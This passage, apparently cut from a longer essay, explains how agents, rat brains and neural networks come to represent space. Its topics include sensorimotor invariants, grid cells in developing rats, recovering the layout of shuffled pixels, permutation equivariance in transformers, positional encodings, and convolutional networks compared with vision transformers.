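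The six dimensions of overlap are the changes in sensation that the rat can produce by moving and that the lights can also produce by moving. Turning one eye is excluded because it changes what that eye receives and leaves the other alone, which no movement of the lights does. Moving a single light is also excluded. The only changes left are those produced when the whole head moves rigidly, or when all nine lights move together in the opposite way. A rigid object in three-dimensional space can shift along three axes and turn about three axes, which makes six.

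To see the arithmetic in a smaller case, suppose a camera slides along a rail and can dim its lens, and two lamps slide along a parallel rail. The camera has three readings: how far right of centre each lamp appears, and the overall brightness. The last column shows the same changes after someone has scrambled the readings *a*, *b* and *c* into *a* + *b*, *b* − *c* and *a* + 2*c*.

| Change | Readings (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Scrambled readings |
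|---|---|---|
| Camera slides right | (−1, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, −1) |
| Lens dims | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −2) |
| First lamp slides right | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Second lamp slides right | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The camera can cause two of these changes and the lamps the other two. The four rows span only three dimensions, so the space of changes the camera can cause and the space the lamps can cause overlap in 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, which corresponds to the rail. If the camera and both lamps slide right together, their three rows add up to zero, so the readings don't change. The scrambled rows also add up to zero, so the algorithm doesn't have to unscramble its signals first.

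In general, let S be the sensory signals, M the motor command and E the state of the world, with S = φ(M, E). Let g be a displacement, such as one centimetre forward. Write g₁(M) for the command that puts the head one centimetre further forward, and g₂(E) for the world with everything in it one centimetre further forward. Then

φ(g₁(M), g₂(E)) = φ(M, E).

If the head and the world make the same movement, sensation does not change. This remains true under any recoding of the signals that loses no information. Philipona and colleagues prove that the changes that leave sensation the same capture everything about φ that does not depend on how the signals are coded.

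For small movements the equation becomes linear. Let A be a matrix whose columns are the 14 directions from the first stage, and B a matrix whose columns are the 27 from the second. The algorithm looked for lists of numbers λ_M and λ_E such that Aλ_M = −Bλ_E, so that a movement of the head exactly cancels a movement of the world. It found six independent solutions, then worked out which motor commands produce them. Random commands had made the head, eyes and eyelids move in an uncoordinated way, but under these commands the head moved as a rigid whole.

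### What the number six establishes

The rat's six movements were arbitrary mixtures of shifts and turns. To separate the shifts from the turns, the algorithm would have to test whether the order of two movements matters. A step forward and a step to the left lead to the same place in either order, while a step forward and a quarter turn do not. Philipona and colleagues were only beginning such experiments.

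Inferring three dimensions from six requires knowing some geometry. In a space of n dimensions, rigid movements have n(n + 1)/2 dimensions, which gives 3 for a plane, 6 for solid space and 10 for four-dimensional space. But a creature that could slide in six independent directions and never turn would also find an overlap of six. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015) comment in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* that knowing the number of dimensions is not the same as having the notion of space.

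The result also depends on the fact that the simulated lights could only move. If they had also been able to brighten and dim, the rat could have cancelled a general dimming by opening both pupils, and the overlap would have had seven dimensions, one of them unrelated to space. The method finds whatever changes the agent can undo, and these correspond to space only if the agent's body and surroundings are of the right kind.

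Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) accept this consequence in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, arguing that a notion of space does not require physical space. One of their agents lives in a world of sounds and develops for pitch what other agents develop for location. Another has a small retina that can slide inside its body but cannot turn, so it treats position as spatial and orientation as something else. This agent does more than count dimensions. Whenever the world shifts, it pairs retina positions before the shift with the positions that give the same readings afterwards. The table of pairs is the same whatever is in view, so a table made from a circle of lights also fits a square, a triangle or a star that has moved equally far. When the world stretched as well as shifted, the agent found less than 3% as many matches, which would let it tell the two cases apart.

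### A map that comes from prediction

The simulated rat's designers derived its procedure from a theory of space. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) asked whether a neural network would learn spatial structure if it only had to predict its next sensation. Their network has an encoder that turns the agent's motor settings into a code of three numbers. A predictor then estimates the next sensory reading from the current reading and the codes for the current and next motor settings. Training aims only to reduce the average squared error of this estimate.

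The experiments used two agents. One lives on a grid of ten by ten squares whose opposite edges join up, and each square has a reading of four numbers that changes smoothly from square to square. Three motors move its sensor within an area of five by five squares. One motor has no effect, and the others act unevenly, so that a setting m between 0 and 1 puts the sensor at 4∛m − 2. The other agent is a three-segment arm that carries a small colour camera around a room containing 16 random objects. Its reading is a list of 768 numbers that doesn't show which pixels are neighbours (recovering the layout of an image is a separate problem).

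Each agent explored in three ways, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz ran every combination 50 times.

| Exploration | Neighbouring positions get similar codes | Equal steps get equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| The world moves between the two readings of a pair | No | No |
| The world never moves | Yes | Only partly |
| The world moves after each pair of readings | Yes | Yes |

They measured neighbourhood by averaging, over all pairs of postures,

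(distance between the two codes) × exp(−50 × distance between the two true positions),

with each distance expressed as a fraction of the largest one. The exponential is close to zero unless the positions are close together, so the measure is large when neighbouring positions have distant codes. For distances, they first found the linear function that best converts codes into true positions, and then averaged the differences between the converted and the true distances.

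The uneven motors show why it helps for the world to move. Settings of 0, 1/8 and 1 put the sensor at −2, 0 and 2. Changing the setting from 0 to 1/8 therefore moves the sensor as far as changing it from 1/8 to 1, but in a still world the agent has no way to discover this. If the whole world shifts two squares to the right, the readings that were at −2 and 0 are now at 0 and 2, so the second motor change produces the same change in sensation that the first did before the shift. A network that represents both motor changes as the same step can use what it learned from one to predict the other.

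The arm gave broadly the same results, with two exceptions. Its network formed a rough map even when the world moved between readings, because the walls give each posture its own typical views. An arm stretched out to the right, for instance, never sees the far left of the room. In a still room, the network sometimes gave similar codes to distant places that looked alike, but this stopped once the room moved. The results were also similar with codes of 25 numbers and with six-motor bodies.

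The map captures only part of the geometry of space. The distance measure allows any linear conversion, so a slanted and stretched map gets a perfect score. Such a map shows when two steps in the same direction are equally long, but not whether a step forward is as long as a step to the left, or which steps are at right angles. No direction in it is special, so the problem of which way the axes point remains. The map gives the sensor's position relative to the agent's own base and covers only movement in a plane without rotation. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave the positions of objects in the room for later work.

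### What the agents still started with

These agents had no built-in coordinates, but their designers built in much else. Both approaches require small movements to cause only small changes in sensation, which Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz call a strong assumption. Both also assume that different places usually look different, which was not true in some of the rooms.

The agents also received signals already sorted into those they controlled and those they did not, and the world held still at the right moments. The simulated rat needed a period in which no light moved. An animal in windy grass has to work out which changes it caused. The first row of the table shows how badly the network did when the world moved at the wrong moment.

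Their exploration was also unusually thorough. The network trained on 150,000 pairs of readings from postures spread evenly over everything the body could do, and the whole room jumped in between. Moving the room is equivalent to moving the agent's base, as when someone carries a baby to another part of the house. Each agent also had a reason to look for structure. The network was penalised for bad predictions, and the agent in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* was assumed to have a drive to represent experience compactly.

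None of these assumptions mentions space or the number three. The simulations are therefore evidence against the claim that experience lacks the information needed to learn about location, at least for an agent that can act and makes some general assumptions about smoothness and about which changes it causes. An animal might still need something built in, because it has to find its way before it has had time to learn.

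### Direction, place and grid cells in rat pups

Rats have several kinds of neuron that respond to where they are or which way they are facing. A place cell, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fires when the rat is in a particular spot. A head-direction cell fires when the rat faces a particular way, wherever it is. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equal triangles covering the floor.

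In 2010 two teams published recordings of head-direction, place and grid cells in rat pups that were exploring for the first time. Discover's blog post *Yes We Kant* called the two papers the most similar its writer had ever read, and took their agreement as evidence that the results were reliable. *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats* (Wills, Cacucci and colleagues, 2010) found that head-direction cells already behaved as in adults. Place cells were active but continued to become more precise and stable, and stable grid cells appeared later. *From Movement to Cognitive Maps* (Abrate, Muessig and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dates from later recordings. Immature head-direction cells appear 11 or 12 days after birth and adult-like ones at 15 days. Place cells appear from day 14 and stable grid cells at day 20, after a transition of only about 24 hours.

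Pups have experiences before they first explore, so later studies tried to separate the effects of the two. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, recorded pups in a standard box 62 centimetres wide and in a small one 20 centimetres wide. At 13 days, before their eyes opened, pups had far more head-direction cells in the small box than in the standard one, and as many in the small box as at 17 to 21 days. Some sense other than sight can therefore keep the signal steady when the walls are near. Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, raised rats for their first few months inside opaque spheres, with no corners or flat walls. As adults these rats still had grid cells, although the cells sometimes took a few days in an ordinary environment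 to fire stably.

The strongest evidence for built-in structure comes from Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, who looked at many cells together rather than at where each one fires. Because a grid cell's lattice repeats, a group of grid cells records position the way some video games do, where a character who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. Joining the left and right edges of such a screen makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a doughnut, or torus. Each possible state of the group is a point on this torus, just as each state of the head-direction cells is a point on a ring.

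Guardamagna and colleagues found the ring by day 9 and the torus by day 10, before pups can see, hear, stand upright or walk properly. The pups began to explore at about day 15 or 16, and the internal maps gradually lined up with landmarks. By three weeks, individual cells fired in stable patterns. The brain seems to start with an unlabelled coordinate system, which experience then links to the world.

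This leaves little time for the kind of learning Poincaré described, which requires an agent to explore. Some learning is still possible, because a newborn pup already pivots on its front legs and feels its surroundings. The evidence also does not confirm everything O'Keefe and Nadel proposed. A torus is a two-dimensional surface that wraps around, unlike three-dimensional Euclidean space, so an animal with a built-in torus still has to relate it to the space it lives in.

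Abrate and colleagues argue that the way a young rat moves shapes how its cells for place and direction develop. They trained a recurrent network of 500 units to predict what a simulated rat would see next, given its current view (32 by 16 pixels, in black and white), its velocity and its rate of turning. The simulated rat's paths imitated those of real pups at the crawling, walking and running stages, and then those of adults. Units that responded to place and direction became more common from the walking stage on, roughly as in recordings from real rats. Based on the model, they also expected many place cells to gradually come to prefer a direction. They then found this in recordings from growing rats, where nobody had reported it before.

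Training on crawling alone did not produce a good map, even with the same total amount of training or with longer gaps between views that made prediction as hard as it is for an adult. Abrate and colleagues conclude that the gradual increase in complexity drives the development. However, a network that started with adult movement developed a good map immediately. The map therefore seems to depend on rich movement, while the order of the stages matters for reproducing the pups' timetable. The model did not learn everything, because it needed simulated grid cells as an extra input to match adult place cells. Abrate and colleagues suggest that real grid cells may depend more on the brain's own wiring than on experience, because they mature so quickly.

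### Do trained networks grow grid cells?

Grid cells probably help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat can do this well enough to return home in a roughly straight line without landmarks. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a network that does the same, with units that responded much like grid cells, but Burak and Fiete had designed its wiring by hand. Several groups later trained networks on path integration without wiring in a grid and reported that grid-like units appeared. This looked like evidence that any agent that learns to keep track of its position will end up with grid cells.

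Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, disputed this after training networks with many different settings. The networks almost always learned path integration, but grid-like units almost never appeared unless the designers had chosen a particular output for the network to produce. Those that did appear lacked key properties of real grid cells.

The network is trained to output the activity of simulated place cells. Each cell's activity forms a bump centred on one spot, surrounded by a dip. The widths of the bump and dip make the target vary mostly at one wavelength, and a network with limited resources will represent that wavelength. The resulting pattern is a square lattice, or a triangular one if the units cannot have negative activity. Targets with a bump but no dip have no preferred wavelength and do not produce a grid, although they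 match real place cells better.

Ben Sorscher and his coauthors, who had developed a theory of this effect, published a defence. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). They do not think the need for finely tuned settings is fatal, since the brain might use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a serious problem. They also think that the literature is more consistent than the dispute suggests and that each ingredient adds something.

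| What the model has to do | What usually results |
|---|---|
| Represent position accurately, with little activity and none below zero | Place cells |
| The same, with one wavelength favoured | Triangular grids whose axes point in different directions |
| The same, and also path integration | One group of grids with aligned axes |
| Path integration and an accurate code that only a nonlinear decoder can read | Several groups with different spacings, as in rats |

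Path integration aligns the grids because it favours a simple rule for updating position. If all the cells in a group have the same lattice, only shifted, then a step north always moves activity from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the rat is. With unaligned lattices, the network would need different rules in different places. A later network by Schaeffer and coauthors used ingredients like those in the last row and produced several aligned groups without simulated place cells as a training target.

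Learning path integration is therefore not enough to produce grid cells. Networks need further constraints, such as economy and non-negative activity, which are general but still inductive biases. Standard trained networks also differ seriously from the brain, because they do path integration with units that respond in parallel bands and can do it without their grid cells. In rats, measured connections suggest that cells with both a grid pattern and a preferred direction shift the activity along as the animal moves.

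Training in these models may also correspond to evolution as much as to a pup's own learning. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network in which place cells appear before grid cells during training, as they do in young rodents. But Guardamagna and colleagues found the torus at day 10, before the earliest recorded place cells at day 14. The brain may not necessarily build the underlying circuits in the same order that the cells begin to fire at stable locations.

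## Position in an image: shuffled pixels and transformers

The camera on the simulated arm produced 768 numbers, with nothing to show which came from neighbouring pixels. Most vision software avoids this problem because engineers store images as grids. Convolution relies on the grid, since a filter that detects edges needs adjacent pixels. Suppose a technician connects the wires of the fruit robot's camera in a random order and loses the wiring plan, so every photograph has its pixels shuffled in the same way. Can the robot work out from the photographs where each pixel belongs?

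Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues posed this puzzle in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007) to test a conjecture by LeCun, which he and Bengio had repeated in a joint article. The conjecture was that the two-dimensional structure of images is very strong prior knowledge, which would take a huge number of bits to specify. If so, a learner with no initial preference among the possible arrangements might be unable to find the right one in a lifetime, or even through evolution.

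### Pixels that vary together

Neighbouring pixels usually fall on the same surface, so across many photographs they tend to brighten and darken together. Le Roux and colleagues used this to draw a map in four steps:

1. For each pair of pixels, compute the correlation ρ between their brightnesses across all the photographs. Ignore its sign, because pixels on opposite sides of an edge can vary in opposite ways and still be close.
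2. Convert the correlation into a distance, D = √(−log|ρ|), so that a strong correlation gives a short distance.
3. Link each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, and measure longer distances along the shortest route through these links. The formula in step 2 is reliable only for pixels that are close together.
4. Find positions on a plane that reproduce these distances as well as possible.

If pixels A, B and C from the shuffled list have correlations of 0.9 (A and B), 0.9 (B and C) and 0.66 (A and C), the corresponding distances are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.64. The pixels therefore lie in a line with B in the middle.

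Le Roux and colleagues tried this on photographs of objects, each 27 by 27 pixels. With 10 photographs, the typical error in a pixel's position was 9.25 pixels, so the map was useless. The error fell to 2.43 with 50 photographs, 1.68 with 100, 1.21 with 1,000 and 1.13 with 2,000. They concluded that about a thousand images are enough to place about a thousand pixels. They measured the errors after turning, scaling and mirroring each map to fit the true grid, because correlations cannot distinguish a scene from its mirror image.

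The puzzle needs so few photographs partly because the number of examples needed to choose among a set of possibilities grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. There are an enormous number of ways to arrange 400 pixels, but the logarithm of that number is only about 2,000. Each photograph also carries information about every pair of pixels, and an image 27 pixels square has 265,356 pairs.

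The method still assumes that pixels which vary together are close together, and Le Roux and colleagues set the number of dimensions to two. They thought the method could probably have inferred that number, because two dimensions clearly dominated in their data. The assumption that inputs which vary together are close together also works for sound. The same procedure recovered a layout of pitch against time from blues recordings cut into 30 pitch bands and 30 moments. The layout of an image can therefore be learned under a very general assumption, and the conjecture was probably wrong.

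*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) also recovers the layout of shuffled pixels, but does so by searching for a transformation of the pixels that leaves the statistics of the images unchanged, as a shift does. On shuffled images of handwritten digits, the recovered layout had a correlation of 0.995 with the true one for images 15 pixels square and 0.947 for images 27 pixels square. The method also worked when the shuffle split each pixel into its bits and mixed those. It needs images whose content can appear anywhere, so the experimenters cropped the digits at random. Its search is harder than the 2007 method's because it looks for a general transformation of all the pixels, not just a pair of coordinates for each.

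### Learning from data with no known layout

Recovering the map is only useful if a network can then learn from the images. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system for this in *URLOST*. It first measures how much information each pair of inputs shares and groups related inputs into clusters, which take the place of image patches. The pixels inside a cluster are still in an arbitrary order, so the system learns a separate conversion for each cluster to make the clusters comparable. Finally, it hides some of the clusters and trains a transformer to fill them in from the rest. None of these stages requires labels.

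Yun and colleagues tested the result on three versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories: the original images, a version with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way, and a version that imitates the retina by sampling finely at the centre and coarsely at the edges. They froze each trained network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its output.

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Retina-like |
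|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (SimCLR) | 90.7% | 47.9% | 38.0% |
| Transformer that fills in hidden square patches | 88.3% | – | – |
| Transformer that fills in hidden single pixels | 56.7% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| URLOST | – | 86.4% | 85.4% |

Shuffling the pixels cut the convolutional network's accuracy almost in half, while URLOST came within two points of a patch-based transformer that had the true grid. Much of this result was due to the clusters, since accuracy on the shuffled images was only 55.7% when random groups of pixels replaced them.

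URLOST also helped with data for which nobody knows the right layout. In one test, more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded to 2,800 pictures, each shown twice, and the task was to match the second response to a picture with the first. URLOST matched 78.8%, against 73.9% for the raw responses. The gain was small in classifying cancers from gene data, where URLOST reached 94.9% and another method that assumes no layout reached 94.2%.

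### Attention without positions

A transformer takes its input as a set of tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of an image or single pixels. Each attention layer gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. The tokens' positions do not affect this average unless the designer supplies them.

A three-word example shows the effect. Let x be 0 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 2 for "man", and let the weight of word *j* in the output for word *i* be proportional to 2 to the power xᵢxⱼ. For "bites", the weights of "dog", "bites" and "man" are proportional to 1, 2 and 4, so the output is (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/7 ≈ 1.43. The other outputs are calculated the same way.

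| Sentence | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| man bites dog | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Swapping the words only swaps their outputs. "Bites" has the same output in both sentences, so later layers cannot use it to determine who bit whom.

The general proof is short, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets it out. Let X be the list of tokens, Q, K and V the queries, keys and values that attention computes from them, and A the matrix of weights, so that the output is f(X) = AV. A matrix P that reorders the tokens turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV. The scores QKᵀ become PQKᵀPᵀ, and because attention converts scores into weights one row at a time, the weights become PAPᵀ. The new output is PAPᵀPV. Since PᵀP leaves everything where it was, this equals PAV, and therefore

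f(PX) = P f(X).

So attention is equivariant to reordering, meaning that shuffling its input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result layer by layer to the whole network. The result holds regardless of how much the network has been trained.

### A new shuffle for every image

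The robot with the badly wired camera could solve its puzzle because the wiring stayed the same. If wires 17 and 402 carry neighbouring pixels in one photograph, they do so in all of them, and the robot can infer this from the correlation between their signals. If the technician rewires the camera at random before every photograph, any two wires are equally likely to carry neighbouring pixels. All the correlations are then equal, so the robot cannot use them to build a map.

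If each image is freshly shuffled, no method can recover how its pixels were arranged. An image of two black and two white pixels might have the black ones in the top row or in the left-hand column. A random shuffle turns either picture into each of the six possible arrangements equally often, so the result gives no clue to which picture it came from. The shuffle preserves only the number of pixels of each colour. A robot could still separate pictures taken by day from pictures taken at night, but it could not tell a row from a column. In this case the data lack the information about position, and something else has to supply it.

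A transformer without positional codes treats an ordered image the same as a shuffled one. How much this lowers accuracy depends on what each token contains. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million images, cut into patches 16 pixels square. It reached 81.2% accuracy without positional codes and 82.8% with learned ones. The pixels within each patch keep their order, and a patch of fur or feathers is apparently good evidence of what is in the picture wherever it lies.

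### Ways of supplying position

Designers add position to a transformer in several ways, and each builds in a different amount.

| Code | How it works | What it builds in |
|---|---|---|
| Learned per index | Adds to each token a list of numbers that belongs to its place in the sequence, random at first and adjusted in training | The fifth token comes from the same place in every input, but nothing makes the fifth and sixth places neighbours |
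| Fixed sine waves | Adds the values of sines and cosines of the position, at several wavelengths | Nearby positions have similar codes |
| Relative | Adds to each attention score a number that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are | A shifted pattern gets the same treatment, often with a preference for nearby tokens |
| Rotary | Turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position | Only the difference between two positions affects the score |

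*Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) gives the rule behind the last column: attention is equivariant to any transformation that leaves the positional codes unchanged. Relative codes do not change when everything shifts together, so attention that uses them is equivariant to shifts. If all positions have the same code, no reordering changes the codes, so attention is equivariant to every reordering, just as it is without codes.

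Rotary codes are the usual choice in language models. In the simplest version, a query is an arrow on a plane at angle α and a key is another at angle β. If the query is at position *i* and the key at position *j*, the code turns them to α + iω and β + jω, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them,

(β − α) + (j − i)ω.

Two tokens therefore get the same score at positions 2 and 5 as at positions 7 and 10. Real models use many such pairs of numbers, each turning at its own speed. The fastest turns one radian per token, while the slowest hardly turn over thousands of tokens.

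Learned position codes have the least built-in structure, so the network has to learn the rest. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They numbered the patches in reading order and gave the network no information that patches one row apart are close. After training, nearby patches had similar codes, and so did patches in the same row or column. Like Le Roux and colleagues' map, this grid came from the statistics of images.

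Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried building the grid into the position codes, but this did no better than numbering the patches in reading order. On a test in which a classifier gets five labelled examples of each category, accuracy was 61.4% without codes, 64.2% with codes in reading order, 64.0% with two-dimensional codes and 64.0% with relative codes. They suggest that the type of code matters little because the model has only 14 × 14 patch positions to learn, rather than 224 × 224 pixel positions.

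### Language models that attend only backwards

The proof about reordering assumes that every token attends to every other. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, since later ones do not exist yet, and this breaks the symmetry. In the three-word example, "bites" in "dog bites man" averages only over "dog" and itself, with weights 1 and 2, so its output is 0.67. In "man bites dog" it averages over "man" and itself, with weights 4 and 2, so its output is 1.67.

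Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained transformers without positional codes and found them competitive with ordinary ones. The researchers could read a token's approximate position from the network's internal activity. They conjectured that the network in effect counts the tokens before each one.

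Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point to another signal of position. The tenth token averages over ten tokens and the eleventh over the same ten and itself, so their outputs are more similar to each other than to the thirtieth token's. They measured how often a token's representation was more similar to that of the closer of two earlier tokens. Before any attention, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer, it happened at least 97% of the time in untrained networks with random connections, and 80% to 95% of the time in trained ones, depending on the task.

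These signals are weaker than a real positional code. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments with sequences in which either the beginning or the end mattered more. Without positional codes, the models learned to favour the beginning but not the end, so the backward restriction biases them towards early tokens but does not give them full positional information.

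Nearby positions also become harder to tell apart later in a text. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, note that if each token averages over everything before it, tokens 990 and 1,000 share 99% of what they average, so their outputs are nearly identical. They studied models that alternate these global layers with local ones, in which a token attends only to a recent window. With a window of 64, a token shares 63 of its 64 terms with the next token, 62 with the one after that, and none with a token 64 places away. The similarity falls by the same amount per step however long the text is, and later layers without position codes use it to favour recent tokens. Dawes and colleagues found this pattern before training, and training strengthened it.

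Developers have moved the same way. In models that mix local and global layers, the global layers went from full rotary codes to partial ones and then to none, as in Kimi K3, a large language model from 2026. The local layers may still have codes, as they did in most of the models that Dawes and colleagues trained. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotary codes on as few as 10% of a model's internal dimensions can work as well as codes on all of them, although the necessary share varies with the model and the length of the text. With no codes, training was slower and sometimes unstable.

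### Removing the codes after training

A model that can do without position codes still learns faster with them. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the start of training, when the representations of all words are nearly the same. Without codes, attention then spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and the adjustments that would make it favour the previous word, for example, are tiny. If all the tokens are identical, the adjustments are exactly zero. Rotary codes let attention use position from the first step.

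The codes cause problems with texts longer than those used in training. The slowest rotations complete only part of a circle within the length of a training text, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. Engineers can slow the rotations to keep the angles within the training range, but this disturbs the parts of the model that match words by content over long distances.

Gelberg and colleagues therefore trained models with rotary codes and then removed the codes. One of their models, with half a billion parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens with the codes and another 2 billion without them. On ordinary text it matched a model that kept its codes throughout and did better than one that never had any. They then asked the models to retrieve one item by its label from texts twice as long as those in training. The model whose codes had been removed succeeded 41.6% of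 the time, and the model that never had any succeeded 36.2% of the time. The best method of rescaling the rotary codes reached 19.4%, and the unmodified rotary model always failed.

Models that other developers had already trained also needed little further training after their position codes were removed. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, recovered more than 95% of its performance after training on less than 1% as much text as in its original training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model that its developers enlarged in stages to 120 billion parameters. They removed its rotary codes partway through an earlier stage, when it had 9 billion. They expected this to help with very long texts but had not measured whether it did.

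Models that attend only backwards can learn order without a built-in position code, so order "cannot be learned" only in the sense that learning it is slow. A built-in code speeds up early training and can be removed once the model has learned what it needed.

### One token for each pixel

Vision transformers also have the grid built in, because the designer groups the pixels into patches of 256 that enter the network together. Nguyen and colleagues removed this grouping by making every pixel a token, with learned codes that started at random. Such a network is given no information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference to it. The researchers compared it with transformers of the same size that used patches of two by two pixels.

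| Task | Patches of 2 × 2 | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, smallest model | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small model | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, small model | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, large model | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The pixel version also generated slightly better images, although for this task its tokens were points in a compressed version of the image, not pixels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for neighbouring pixels is useful but not fundamental.

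The comparison favours pixels in one respect, because they give the network four times as many tokens, and so far more computation, for the same image. That computation rises steeply with image size. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches, or about 38,000 pairs of tokens for attention to compare. As single pixels it has 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed and shrank the image to fit, single pixels gave the worst result because so little of the picture was left, so patches remain the practical choice for now.

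In URLOST, a transformer that had learned to fill in single pixels reached only 56.7%, against 88.3% for patches. Yun and colleagues had frozen the network and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Nguyen and colleagues instead went on training the whole network with labels, and on CIFAR-100 pixels reached 87.7% and patches 87.4%. The results may differ because the filling-in task alone doesn't teach a pixel-level network much that a simple classifier can use.

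Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every ImageNet picture in the same way before cutting it into patches. Swapping 10,000 pairs of pixels lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but swapping 25,000, which moves nearly every pixel, lowered it from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position codes had reduced it by only about a point and a half. After the shuffle, each token holds 256 pixels from a different set of places scattered across the picture, yet the network reads all tokens with the same connection strengths. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this sharing, which their pixel version keeps, is the built-in structure that matters. That would also explain why URLOST needs to learn a separate conversion for each cluster.

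### Convolution and transformers as data grow

Convolution has the grid, the preference for neighbours and the sharing of connections built in. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have much less of this structure, and found that its benefit depended on the amount of training data. After training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million images they were more accurate, and the best reached 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images. When trained on subsets of those images, one transformer was much worse than a comparable convolutional network at 9 million images and better at 90 million. Adding a convolutional front end helped small transformers but made no difference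 to large ones. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Later work undermined the conclusion many researchers drew from this, that built-in structure becomes a handicap once data are plentiful. This was partly because the early comparisons used old designs of convolutional network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised design, ConvNeXt, which matched or beat similar-sized transformers of a leading type after training on about 14 million images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.2% to 90.3% for transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that either type performs better in a fair comparison, though they allowed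 that transformers have practical advantages, such as using the same components for images and text.

With little data, the difference remains large. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compared a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch, counting only the error that a network could still have removed by learning. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the convolutional network's error fell from 0.160 to 0.026, while the transformer's fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. The transformer was slightly ahead at 100 images, so convolution's advantage here was that it gained more from each additional image. *X-Distill* (2026) notes that convolutional networks remain popular in fields such as medical diagnosis and factory inspection, where large labelled datasets are rare.

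*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (November 2026) uses a different measure, how closely a network's activity matches that of the visual cortex. It reports that a convolutional network modelled on the brain scored highly after very little training, while transformers lagged. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake the convolutional network.

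Developers now often use both. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images, about 1.7 billion of them according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026). They built in part of the grid by giving the transformer rotary codes for rows and columns. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it, including ConvNeXt models with 29 to 198 million parameters that can run on a phone or a sensor. These models learn from the much larger transformer but have the grid built in through convolution.

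## Grid puzzles: what a built-in two-dimensional layout buys

Sorting photographs into categories takes little knowledge of position. Without position codes, Nguyen and colleagues' transformer lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. Small errors matter much more in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Each puzzle also comes with only a few examples, so a solver cannot easily make up for missing structure with more data.

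### Two examples and a test

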